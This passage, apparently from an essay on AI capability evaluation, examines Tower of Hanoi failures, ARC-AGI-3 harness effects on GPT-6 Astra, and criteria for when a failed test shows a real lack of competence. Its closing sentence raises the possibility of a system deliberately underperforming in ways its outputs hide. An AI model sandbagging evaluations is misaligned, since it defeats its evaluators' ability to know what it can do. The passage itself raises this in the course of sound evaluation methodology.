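Random slips at a steady rate don't explain the failures well either. Claude was nearly perfect with five discs. If that means it solved 95% of those puzzles, it made a mistake about once in 600 moves, and at that rate it would make one in the first 50 moves only about 8% of the time. Yet with 12 discs it sometimes went wrong before move 50, though it got through more than 100 moves with ten. Something about the larger puzzles must have made even the early moves less reliable.

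Giving the models the algorithm didn't help them with the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. They no longer had to discover the method, but they still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. So the models could have the right rule and still be unable to carry it out in a long written list. Lawsen's programs are consistent with this, because writing a rule down is a different task from following it for hundreds of moves.

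The programs are also only modest evidence of understanding. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise for programming students, so the models had probably seen programs that solve it many times. Lawsen ran few trials and gave no exact scores. A better test would be to change the rules, for example by banning moves between two of the pegs, and ask for a new program.

Nobody in this exchange gave people the same task. A person with wooden discs can see where every disc is, but one who had to write out 255 moves without discs or a drawing might well make a mistake too. The models in the dispute date from the first half of 2025, so their results are weak evidence of how far a current model would get. The results do show that those models were unreliable at following long procedures in writing, but not that they failed to understand the puzzle.

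### Which system failed

In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, where it had to rely on its own notes, and 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning. Both scores therefore measure the model together with its harness.

The lower score is poor evidence that the model couldn't work out the games, because nearly all its failures disappeared when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning. The score is still a good measure of how Astra performs with the standard harness, and it is the fairer figure for comparing Astra with other models tested that way.

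Whether the second harness gave Astra unfair help depends on what the games are meant to measure. If they measure the ability to discover rules, preserving Astra's reasoning seems fair, because Astra produced it and human players remember their thoughts too. If they measure whether a model can decide what to write down, the second harness does part of the task being tested.

### When a failure counts

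Harnesses are one part of elicitation, the choice of prompts, tools, examples and computing budget by which an evaluator draws out what a system can do. A failure is good evidence that a system lacks a competence if all of these hold:

- The failure persists when the evaluator varies the elicitation.
- Any comparison with people gives both sides similar instructions, practice and equipment.
- The system had an adequate budget.
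- The system still failed with help that removed other obstacles without supplying the competence itself.

The first condition depends on who chooses the prompts. Someone who hopes to expose a weakness has little reason to look for better prompts, so it helps if a person who expects the system to succeed chooses some of them. To test whether the token budget is too small, an evaluator can keep raising the limit until the score stops improving. If a model does no better with 60,000 tokens than with 30,000, a shortage of tokens probably isn't causing its failures.

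The last condition is the hardest to apply, because whether help is fair depends on what the test measures. A program that counts letters is fair help in a test of analogies but would invalidate a test of counting. Giving a model the Tower of Hanoi algorithm is fair if the test is whether it can follow a procedure, but not if the test is whether it can find one.

Golsefid's questions with impossible premises show how the rule would work. OpenAI's o4-mini usually missed the impossibility, but the prompt had asked for a number. An evaluator could drop that request, try several other wordings, allow more reasoning and give people the same questions with the same instructions. If o4-mini still calculated an answer where most people objected, that would be strong evidence that it doesn't check whether a problem makes sense. Telling it to look for impossible premises would be a different test,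 because the ability being tested is noticing them without being told.

A system might also underperform on purpose, which its outputs alone may not reveal.
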